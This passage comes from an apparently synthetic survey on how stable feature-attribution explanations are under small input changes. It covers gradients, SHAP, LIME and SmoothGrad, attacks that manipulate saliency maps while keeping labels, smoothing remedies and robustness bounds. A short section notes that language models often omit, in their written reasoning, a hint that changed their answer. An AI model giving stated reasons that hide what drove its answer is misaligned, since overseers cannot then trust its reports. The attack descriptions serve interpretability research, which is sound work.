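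Agarwal and colleagues applied their measures to seven methods of assigning importance to input features, one of them random, using datasets on credit, bail and income. They made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 test points per dataset. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable, by an average of 12.7%, when changes in the explanation were measured relative to changes in the hidden units and in the model's output scores.

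### Comparing rankings

People who read an explanation often look only at the highest-ranked features, so other measures compare rankings. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, give the example of a classifier that labels "I love classical music" positive. Before a small change to the input, the words in order of importance are "love", "classical", "I", "music". After it, they are "classical", "music", "love", "I". The common measures give these results:

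| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-feature flip | Whether the highest-ranked feature changed | Yes |
| Top-2 overlap | Share of the top two that stayed in the top two | 50% |
| Top-2 Jaccard similarity | Features in both top twos, divided by features in either | 1/3 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n³ − n) | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs | 0 |

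Both correlations are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The flip rate, the share of test cases in which the top feature changed, is easy to understand but sensitive to near-ties, such as the Shapley values of 0.52 and 0.50 above. Jaccard similarity falls faster than overlap. If one of the top five features changes, the overlap is 80% but the Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.67.

### Why the label and the confidence should stay the same

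When a change to the input switches the label from "yes" to "no", we would expect the explanations before and after to differ, because one explains why the network answered "yes" and the other why it answered "no". Agarwal and colleagues therefore count only input changes that do not change the label.

An explanation can change even when the label doesn't. Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, so they have to change whenever the input's score does. If both inputs of the two-input network fall by 0.42, from (1.02, 1.00) to (0.60, 0.58), the label is still "yes" and x1 is still the larger input, but the Shapley values fall from (0.52, 0.50) to (0.31, 0.29) because the score is lower.

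A stricter test also requires the model's confidence (the softmax value of the predicted label) to stay nearly the same. Any large change in the attributions is then mostly a change in how they divide credit among the features.

### Altering photographs to change their explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, adapted the search for adversarial examples to explanations. They searched within an L-infinity ball around each image for the largest change in the explanation, and discarded any altered image whose label changed. The search follows gradients, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region, so the gradient's rate of change there is zero and gives the search no direction. They therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, during the search, then tested the altered images on the original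 network.

The experiment used SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. The largest changes moved each colour value by up to 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The explanations came from gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. In one example, a photograph of a trailer truck kept its label, but the area highlighted by the explanation moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The network's confidence did not change significantly in any of the images.

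Even random noise of that size left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. That figure overstates the change in the explanation, because a 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and neighbouring pixels with similar attributions can easily swap ranks. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the highlighted areas. The deliberate searches moved those areas and reduced the overlap in the top 1,000 much further. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

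"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" also tests influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that affected it most. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, after a change of size 8 to the test image, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five. The network labelled one altered sunflower image "sunflower" with more confidence than before, but the most influential training images were now of pink and red roses.

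The directions that change an explanation most can differ from those that change the prediction most. They are the same in a network with a single nonlinear step, but Ghorbani and colleagues showed mathematically that this no longer holds with two layers. The researchers also measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the fragility of explanations and of predictions as potentially orthogonal (at right angles). A search for a label change may therefore miss the inputs where the explanation changes most.

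Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new explanation in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a cat. In another example, the highlighted pixels spelled out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. Their search minimised

‖e(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

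where g(x) is the network's output and γ (gamma) sets how much weight the search gives to preserving it.

They tried this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods. Every photograph kept its label, and the probabilities for all the labels stayed nearly the same, with a median change of about 0.001. The altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals. The search also worked on three other networks.

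These experiments show that a label and its confidence can hold while the explanation changes almost completely. They don't measure how often that happens by chance, because each altered image came from a search over hundreds of steps.

### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their result with geometry. All the inputs that get the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it keeps the score the same but turns the gradient sharply.

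In the two-input network, the contour for a score of 0.52 consists of two straight lines that meet at (1.02, 1.02). On one line x1 is 1.02 and x2 is smaller, and on the other x2 is 1.02 and x1 is smaller. The inputs (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02) are on either side of the corner, 0.04 apart along the contour, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn in a network that uses softplus. Once every gradient is rescaled to length 1, the change between two points on the same contour is at most

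β × C × (distance along the contour),

where C depends on the weights and β (beta) sets how closely softplus follows ReLU. Softplus is (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt)). A large β gives a sharp bend like ReLU's, and a small β gives a gentle one. Since ReLU corresponds to an infinite β, the formula sets no limit for a ReLU network.

Their remedy, β-smoothing, calculates the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus and a small β, while the original network still makes the predictions. The two-input network's original formula, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 − 0.5, contains a single ReLU. Replacing it with softplus gives these gradients:

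| β | At (1.02, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.02) | Largest error in the copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 100 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.88) | 0.007 |
| 10 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.07 |
| 1 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.69 |

Smoothing makes the explanation more stable but less faithful to the network that made the prediction. With β at 1, the smoothed copy's score is never below 0.19, so the copy labels every input "yes", including (0, 0), and its gradient explains a classifier that behaves differently from the original. With β at 10, the copy's scores are close to the original's and its gradient still changes by only 0.10 per feature, so a compromise between stability and faithfulness is possible in this example.

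Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well for image classifiers. It restored the original explanations of altered photographs and made the search for such alterations less successful, even when the search targeted the smoothed explanation. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 runs per explanation, whereas β-smoothing needed one. Neither method changes the network, unlike remedies that use training.

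### Edits to text in six language models

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested changes closer to ordinary use than deliberate attempts to manipulate an explanation. It took 200 texts from each of three datasets (shorter film reviews, longer film reviews and news topics) and applied six kinds of change at three strengths. The changes were swapped characters, deleted characters, synonyms, deleted words, reordered words, and translation into German and back. With six models, this made 64,800 cases.

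The explanations came from occlusion, which measures a word's importance by how much the model's confidence drops when that word is deleted. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which convert a text into numbers that a separate output layer classifies. The Qwen and Llama models are decoders, which generate text; here they classified by choosing between the names of the labels.

| Model | Weights | Label stayed the same | Top word changed when the label did not |
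|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 99.2% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 100.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 96.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 96.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 96.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 98.5% | 7.5% |

The encoders' labels were more stable than the decoders', but their explanations were far less stable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decoders, especially large ones, have more consistent explanations. They acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of size, because even the smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many weights as either encoder.

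The average also hides large differences between the kinds of change. Over all cases, including the few where the label changed, the flip rates were:

| Change | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Reordered words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms and translation | about 3% | about 2% |

When the edits were meant to preserve the meaning, the top word almost never changed in either group. The high averages come largely from edits that damage the text. Random deletion of the top word itself, which forces a change, accounts for only about 12 of the 83 percentage points, because the deletions removed at most 5%, 10% or 20% of the words.

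The way the study counts flips may account for more. Its formula compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. If "great" is the top word in "a truly great film" and the edit deletes "a", "great" moves from the third word to the second and the formula counts a flip. In a 200-word review, deleting 5% of the words almost always shifts a word in the middle. If the software followed the formula, it would have counted many flips where the top word stayed the same. But translation should also shift positions, so its flip rate of about 3% is hard to explain this way unless most texts came back nearly unchanged.

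The way the study breaks ties could lower the decoders' rates. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves its confidence at 1 after rounding, every word has an importance of zero. The study breaks ties in favour of the leftmost word, so the first word would rank highest both before and after the edit, and the explanation would count as stable although it contained no information. Zhang and colleagues recognise that very high confidence might distort the results, but their check selects only cases with an unchanged label, which does not rule out this problem.

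The encoders' results may also be unreliable. RoBERTa kept its label in every case, even when edits deleted a fifth of the words in a one-sentence film review. A working sentiment classifier should sometimes change its answer when a review loses a word like "not". The published versions of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have no output layer trained for these tasks, and the paper reports neither such training nor the encoders' accuracy. An untrained output layer could produce the same pattern of results by giving nearly every text the same label and leaving the ranking of words close to arbitrary.

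Zhang and colleagues also checked that the result was not specific to the top word. The average Jaccard similarity of the top five words was 0.62 for BERT and 0.89 for Llama 70B. This check would not remove the problems with ties or training. The study is stronger evidence that an explanation can change while the label stays the same than that encoders' explanations fail half the time.

### Intrusion detection with nearly constant confidence

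Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, controlled the confidence as well as the label. The models classify traffic between internet-connected devices as harmless or as an attack. They are a decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees) and XGBoost (which adds up many small trees), so none of them is a neural network. Tolay explained their predictions with TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values directly from the trees, so the results contain no noise from sampling different feature orders.

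Tolay started from 50 harmless and 50 attack records and changed only nine continuous measurements, such as the traffic rate. The typical change was 1% of the range covered by the middle half of the validation data. A changed record counted only if the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence moved by no more than 0.05. The averages over the original records were:

| Model | Top-5 Jaccard | Spearman correlation | Change in attributions |
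|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The last column is the total change in the attributions, scaled so that records with large and small attributions are comparable. The decision tree and the random forest had about the same Jaccard similarity as the decoders that Zhang and colleagues tested (0.85 to 0.89). XGBoost's was lower than the decoders' but higher than the encoders' (about 0.6). The median XGBoost comparison had a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, meaning that one of the top five features was replaced, but the rankings as a whole hardly changed.

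For the decision tree, the change in attributions was 0.28 for attacks and 0.05 for harmless traffic. The other two models showed the same pattern less strongly. Analysts mostly need explanations for suspected attacks, and the overall average makes those explanations look more dependable than they are.

The limit of 0.05 on the change in confidence was also less strict for XGBoost than for the other models. TreeSHAP divides XGBoost's log-odds among the features. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an attack to the probability of harmless traffic. A rise in confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 is within the limit, but it raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9, so the attributions must add up to 2.3 more. Some of XGBoost's extra instability may come from such changes rather than from credit shifting between features.

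Doubling the size of the changes lowered the average Jaccard similarity slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75 for XGBoost and from 0.89 to 0.86 for the random forest. Tolay's results suggest that small, realistic changes usually leave most of an explanation intact in these tree models. They don't show how neural networks would behave on the same data.

### Separating the model's share from the method's

When an explanation changes, the cause could be the network, the explanation method or both. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change to the network. They argue that a gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered input, so if the gradients differ, the network's sensitivity has changed too.

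Tang and colleagues tried to test whether changes in an explanation come from the model or from the explanation method. They explained text classifiers with LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values. LIME deletes random words from a text many times, records the model's confidence each time, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. In one condition, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the words, so that the noise passed through the model. In the other, they left the text alone and added noise to the model's output probabilities. If the explanations changed in the second condition, the method had to be responsible, because the model's input was unchanged.

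The rankings grew less similar as input noise increased but stayed the same at every level of output noise. This held for three kinds of network and four datasets. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is the more likely source of unstable explanations.

There may be a simpler reason why output noise had no effect. Suppose a classifier's confidence that a sentence is positive is 0.90, and that it falls to 0.60 without "love" and to 0.80 without "classical". The drops are 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose the noise then adds 0.2 to the probability of "positive" and subtracts 0.1 from that of "negative", and the method divides both by their new total, 1.1. If the same noise applies to every version of the sentence, the drops become 0.27 and 0.09. Both shrink by the same factor, so "love" still ranks first.

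The same happens with any noise that is constant across the versions, as long as the new total is positive. The noise cancels when the method subtracts one confidence from another, so the Shapley rankings cannot change, and neither can LIME's if its formula includes a constant term. If the noise was constant, the unchanged rankings follow from arithmetic and are not evidence that the methods are stable. Fresh noise for each version would test their stability, but the paper does not specify which kind was used. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the range of a probability. Fresh noise of that size would probably have scrambled the rankings, so the unchanged rankings suggest that the noise was constant.

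Tang and colleagues give better support for part of their conclusion with a separate calculation. They simulated the equations that LIME solves for a 20-word sentence and calculated their condition number, which limits how much the equations can magnify an error. It was below 7 in all 500 simulations, so a 1% error in the model's outputs would change LIME's weights by roughly 7% at most. This suggests that LIME does not turn tiny changes in confidence into completely different explanations. The calculation leaves out the variation from LIME's random choice of words to delete, which repeated runs on the same text would reveal.

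### Paraphrases and written reasoning

A paraphrase can change every word of a text, so comparing attributions before and after requires a way to match the words. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different texts with the same label, before and after rewording the texts with synonyms. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of attributions are in the same proportions.

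However, texts with the same label are not necessarily close to each other. One film review may be positive because of the acting and another because of the script. Their explanations should differ, so low similarity does not necessarily mean that either explanation is unstable. Sakib and colleagues also caution that their score "inherits explainer noise", meaning it includes any instability in SHAP itself.

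When the explanation is a language model's written reasoning, a test has to distinguish a change in wording from a change in the reason given. Suppose a model is told that a car's brake circuits 1 and 2 have pressures of 1.02 and 1.00, and that the car passes if either is above 0.5. It answers, "Yes, circuit 1 is above 0.5." After a paraphrase of the question, it might answer, "The car passes because the first circuit's pressure exceeds the limit," which gives the same reason in different words. It might instead answer, "Yes, circuit 2 is above 0.5," which differs by one character but relies on a different fact. A measure of textual similarity would rate the rewording as the bigger change, even though the reason stayed the same.

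A better comparison lists the facts and rules that each answer relies on. It also needs a baseline, because many language models choose their words partly at random and can give different reasons when asked the same question twice. If the stated reasons differ in 15% of repeated questions and 20% of paraphrased ones, the paraphrase accounts for only about five percentage points. Deciding whether two answers give the same reasons adds further uncertainty. In Young's study of hints, the choice of classification method alone could change the rates by more than ten percentage points.

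A model's stated grounds can also change without a change in how it computes its answer. Either pressure is enough for the car to pass, so a model could check both every time and include only one in its explanation. Conversely, Young found that models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer, so a model's written reasons could stay the same after a paraphrase while something they leave out determines the answer.

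## Conditions under which stable predictions come with stable reasons

A stable label does not limit how much an explanation can change. The explanation is guaranteed to be stable only if the network meets a further condition, which depends on the type of explanation. A gradient stays nearly the same if the slope of the score changes slowly as the input changes. Shapley values stay nearly the same if the score changes slowly, including at inputs with some features removed.

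### A limit on how fast the gradient changes

Suppose that between any two inputs in the ball, no entry of the gradient changes by more than L times the distance between them. Every x′ in the ball is within ε of x, so for every feature i

|∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ − ∂F/∂xᵢ at x| ≤ Lε.

With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, each gradient attribution moves by at most 0.05. If two features' attributions are 0.2 apart at x, they are still at least 0.1 apart everywhere in the ball, so they keep their order. In general, the order cannot change when the gap is larger than 2Lε.

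This L limits how fast the gradient can change, whereas the L in a Lipschitz certificate for a label limits how fast the score can change. For the two-input network, the L for the score is 1, but no L exists for the gradient because it jumps at the line x1 = x2.

Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy produces a smoothed copy that does have a slope limit, L. Under L-infinity, L is β/2, so β = 1 gives L = 0.5. At (1.41, 1.00), the copy's gradient is (0.60, 0.40). Within 0.1 of that point, the gradient changes most at (1.31, 1.10), where it is (0.55, 0.45), so x1 still has the larger entry. At (1.02, 1.00), the two entries are only 0.01 apart, and a change within 0.1 can still flip their order.

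For a smooth function, the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, limits how much the gradient can change. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the gradient's change within an L2 ball around an input x by the radius times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. The theorem is approximate because it uses only the curvature at x. A strict guarantee needs the largest absolute eigenvalue anywhere in the ball.

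Integrated gradients need a limit over a larger region, because they average the gradient along a line from a baseline that is usually far outside the ball. If the slope limit L holds along every line from the baseline b to the ball, and no gradient entry there is larger than G, the attribution for feature i moves by at most

(G + ½ L |xᵢ − bᵢ|) × ε.

The factor of ½ appears because the lines to x and x′ start at the same point and separate gradually. For the smoothed copy at (1.41, 1.00), with a baseline of (0, 0) and ε = 0.1, x1's attribution can change by at most 0.135. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derive a limit of the same form for a single-layer network.

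### When a limit on the score is enough

A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two scores. If each score can change by at most L times the distance between x and x′, each difference can change by at most twice that, and so can the average. In the two-input network L is 1, and (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02) are 0.02 apart, so no Shapley value can change by more than 0.04. The actual change was 0.02. The same argument covers occlusion but not gradients or integrated gradients, which use slopes instead of scores and both jumped between these inputs.

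Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, extend this argument to networks that meet the score limit only most of the time. They define an explanation method's astuteness as the probability that two data points within a distance r of each other get explanations that differ by at most λ (lambda) times the distance between them. Their condition on the network is that the scores of such pairs differ by at most L times the distance with probability at least 1 − α. For n features and L2 distance, they prove these lower limits on astuteness:

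| Method | λ | Astuteness is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2L√n | 1 − β, where β is at least α |
| Occlusion and other methods that remove one feature | 2L√n | 1 − α |
| RISE, which averages the score over random sets of features that include the one in question | L√n | 1, if the limit L always holds |

The weak point is that Shapley values depend on inputs with some features set to zero. Khan and colleagues assume that the data distribution includes such inputs, and that β approaches α when they are very rare. But if they are very rare, a condition on most pairs of data points constrains the network's outputs for them very little. A network could be smooth on ordinary photographs and erratic on photographs with half the pixels blacked out. Khan and colleagues state that the result for occlusion needs no extra assumption, although occlusion also involves running the network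 on altered inputs. The safest case is a score limit that holds for every pair of inputs, including those with missing features.

Khan and colleagues compared the predicted and observed astuteness for seven datasets, four classifiers and three explanation methods. The observed value was higher than predicted in all 84 combinations. The average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761, so the guarantee is often very loose. They set r to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as nearby, which makes this a much broader test than comparing inputs in a small ball.

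They also trained a four-layer network under three conditions: a strong limit on L, a weak limit and no limit. The network with the strong limit reached an astuteness of 1 at smaller values of λ than the other two. Part of that improvement could come from the scale of the scores. Dividing the two-input network's score by ten divides every change in its attributions by ten, which raises astuteness at a fixed λ without changing the labels or rankings.

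The limits don't predict which method will be the most stable in practice. RISE has half the λ of the other two methods, but it consistently had the lowest astuteness in the experiments. The theory also doesn't cover the common version of LIME for tabular data, which sorts each feature's values into bins. Two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations no matter how smooth the network is.

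### Whether training for stable predictions steadies explanations

Researchers noticed that adversarial training, besides making labels more stable, makes gradient maps, which show the gradient for each pixel, look more like the object in the picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance with a quantity called alignment:

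|x · g| / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient, the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bars stand for L2 size. For a linear score with no constant term, alignment equals the L2 stability radius.

Etmann and colleagues made networks more stable by penalising large gradients of the loss, not by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median stability radius also had a larger median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose and then levelled off. Within any one ImageNet network, however, an image's radius was not visibly correlated with its alignment.

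Alignment also doesn't measure whether an explanation is stable. In the two-input network, alignment is 1.02 at both (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02), although the gradient turns by 90 degrees between the two points.

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability directly, using Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). For each dataset, they trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an added block that blurs the outputs of an early layer. They compared explanations on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

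Adversarial training made the maps more similar before and after random noise. But relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the scores, got worse. Lower values are better:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Output stability, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
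| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Output stability, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Output stability, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the label is unchanged and the scores barely move. Their measure, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in scores, may exaggerate this effect. Adversarial training is meant to reduce changes in the scores, so the ratio can rise even if the explanation moves as much as before. The noise comparison doesn't have this problem, so the training probably did make the explanations more stable for a given change in the input.

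Blurring improved output stability compared with adversarial training alone, but the ordinary network had the best value in every case. The same was true for integrated gradients. The ImageNette results provide little evidence about stable networks, since adversarial training raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove the stronger result that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". For gradients, "robust" has to mean more than a stable label or a Lipschitz score, because the two-input network has both at (1.02, 1.00) and its gradient still jumps.

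### Training that targets the gradient or the ranking

Developers can also train a network to keep its explanations stable. One direct method, described in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), searches during training for a small change to each image that alters its gradient map, and adds a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the original and altered maps. A larger penalty made the maps significantly more stable and had little effect on accuracy.

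Wang and colleagues avoid the search by penalising curvature. Inside a linear region, a ReLU network's score has no curvature to penalise, so they use the Hessian of the training loss, which curves because of softmax. For two labels, its largest eigenvalue is

p(1 − p) × ‖gradient of the score‖²,

where p is the softmax value for "yes". This penalty can miss the jumps between regions. If the two-input network's score is multiplied by 1,000, p is so close to 1 at (1.02, 1.00) that the penalty is practically zero, but the gradient still jumps from (1000, 0) to (0, 1000).

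The penalty nevertheless helped in practice. Wang's team trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes to 500 images that would disrupt the explanations of the networks' predictions. For all the attribution methods tested, the explanations held up better on nearly every measure with the penalty than after ordinary training. The team kept training accuracy the same across the training methods compared.

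In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) focus on which features rank highest because, they argue, the usual distances between explanations don't match what people perceive. Their training method, R2ET, is meant to keep those features ranked highest. An earlier paper, *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports that R2ET made explanations harder to manipulate while retaining accuracy. A stable ranking is a weaker result than a stable gradient, since attributions can change a lot while their order stays the same.

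SmoothGrad, unlike these training methods, allows a proof that no disruptive change exists. Wang and colleagues show that if the score's absolute value never exceeds F and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed gradient changes between two inputs by at most 2F/σ² times their L2 distance. This bound holds even for a ReLU network and requires no retraining.

The guarantee is weak unless the noise is large. For a softmax value, F is 1, so with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.25 the smoothed gradient can change by up to 3.2, a limit too loose to be informative. With σ = 1, the limit is 0.2, but the noise is then as large as the whole range from black to white. The proof also covers the exact average over the noise, which software only estimates.

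### Keeping units in the same state

If a ReLU network's activation pattern is the same throughout the ball, its gradient is constant there, so L is zero. For example, the two-input network's only ReLU unit stays on throughout any L-infinity ball of radius less than 0.25 around (1.50, 1.00), and the gradient is (1, 0) at every input in that ball.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method meant to bring networks closer to this condition. For each training image, the method uses gradient search to look for the nearby image that most changes the hidden layers' behaviour. The loss then penalises that change, along with any change in the output.

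The loss can't use the number of switched units directly, because that number changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues instead use the cosine similarity between the sums that each layer's units receive for two images. This only approximates the number of switched units. If two units receive 1 and 0.01 for one image and 1 and −0.01 for the other, the similarity is 0.9998, even though the second unit has switched off.

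The table compares four training methods on the largest MNIST network, which has about 1.9 million weights. TRADES and Madry are common forms of adversarial training, and ReLU Stable is an earlier way to reduce switching. A unit counts as stable if a calculation of its possible range shows that it can't switch anywhere in the ball.

| Training | Accuracy | Stable units, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
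|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron behaviour consistency | 99.0% | 92.1% | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| TRADES | 99.1% | 78.4% | 17.2% | 0.1% |
| Madry | 99.3% | 69.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| ReLU Stable | 99.3% | 48.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

At ε = 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks still classified about 96% of images correctly under a 100-step PGD attack, but the calculation ruled out switching for fewer than a fifth of their units. Adversarial training can therefore make labels hard to change without keeping the activation pattern constant. The calculated ranges are often too wide, so some of the remaining units may never switch.

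Consistency training lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points compared with the other methods here. Combining it with Madry's training lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 5.7 points across three MNIST networks.

Liu and colleagues designed the method to speed up verification and did not measure attributions. At ε = 0.2, it allowed α,β-CROWN to prove 46.3% of the large network's predictions correct and stable, compared with at most 2.3% for the other methods. The effect on gradients is less certain, because even when 92.1% of the units are stable, the rest may switch, and a single switch can change the gradient. Even a fixed activation pattern inside the ball doesn't determine integrated gradients, because their baseline lies outside it.

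### Stable explanations that are less faithful

The most stable explanation gives the same attributions for every input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "vacuous constant explanation" and shows that it is optimal if low sensitivity is the only goal. A constant gradient is correct for a linear score, but not for the two-input network.

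SmoothGrad, like β-smoothing, carries a milder form of the same risk. Wang and colleagues prove that it gives the ordinary gradient of a blurred copy of the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes ReLU networks as relying on fine, rapidly varying detail, which SmoothGrad removes by explaining a surrogate. Tan and Tian prove that SmoothGrad explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust.

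With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives the two-input network attributions of about (0.56, 0.44) at (1.02, 1.00) and (0.44, 0.56) at (1.00, 1.02). Each attribution changes by about 0.11, whereas each component of the ordinary gradient changes by 1. But at the first input, the SmoothGrad attributions imply that raising x2 by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.0044, when it has no effect.

One reply is that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the size of the change it is supposed to predict. The blurred copy is less accurate than the gradient for tiny changes but can be more accurate for larger ones. For example, raising x2 by 0.10 from the same input raises the score by 0.08. The gradient predicts no change, while SmoothGrad predicts an increase of 0.044. SmoothGrad also wrongly predicts a fall of 0.044 if x2 drops by 0.10, but its larger error over these two changes is 0.044, compared with 0.08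 for the gradient.

Another reply is to make the network itself smoother, so that a stable explanation is also an accurate one. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for this. The researchers trained text classifiers with a penalty on large gradients and a form of adversarial training, then tested them on six datasets with five attribution methods. Fidelity measures improved in every setting. The training also rewarded agreement between the model's attention and its attributions, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of greater robustness.

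*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because some findings should hold across different methods. Agreement between methods is useful evidence, but methods can also agree because they all smooth away the same detail.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies image classifiers that could learn shortcuts, which are features that accompany the right label in training but not necessarily elsewhere. One training objective made the classifiers more robust when the shortcut changed but lowered the fidelity of their explanations. The paper concludes that fidelity has to be measured separately from robustness. Its experiments concern robustness to shortcuts rather than to small input changes, so they don't directly test the claim about smoother networks.

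Retraining also replaces the model that needed explaining. If a bank retrains its loan classifier to make its scores smoother, an applicant can get a stable and faithful explanation of the new classifier's decision, but she still doesn't know why the old one rejected her.
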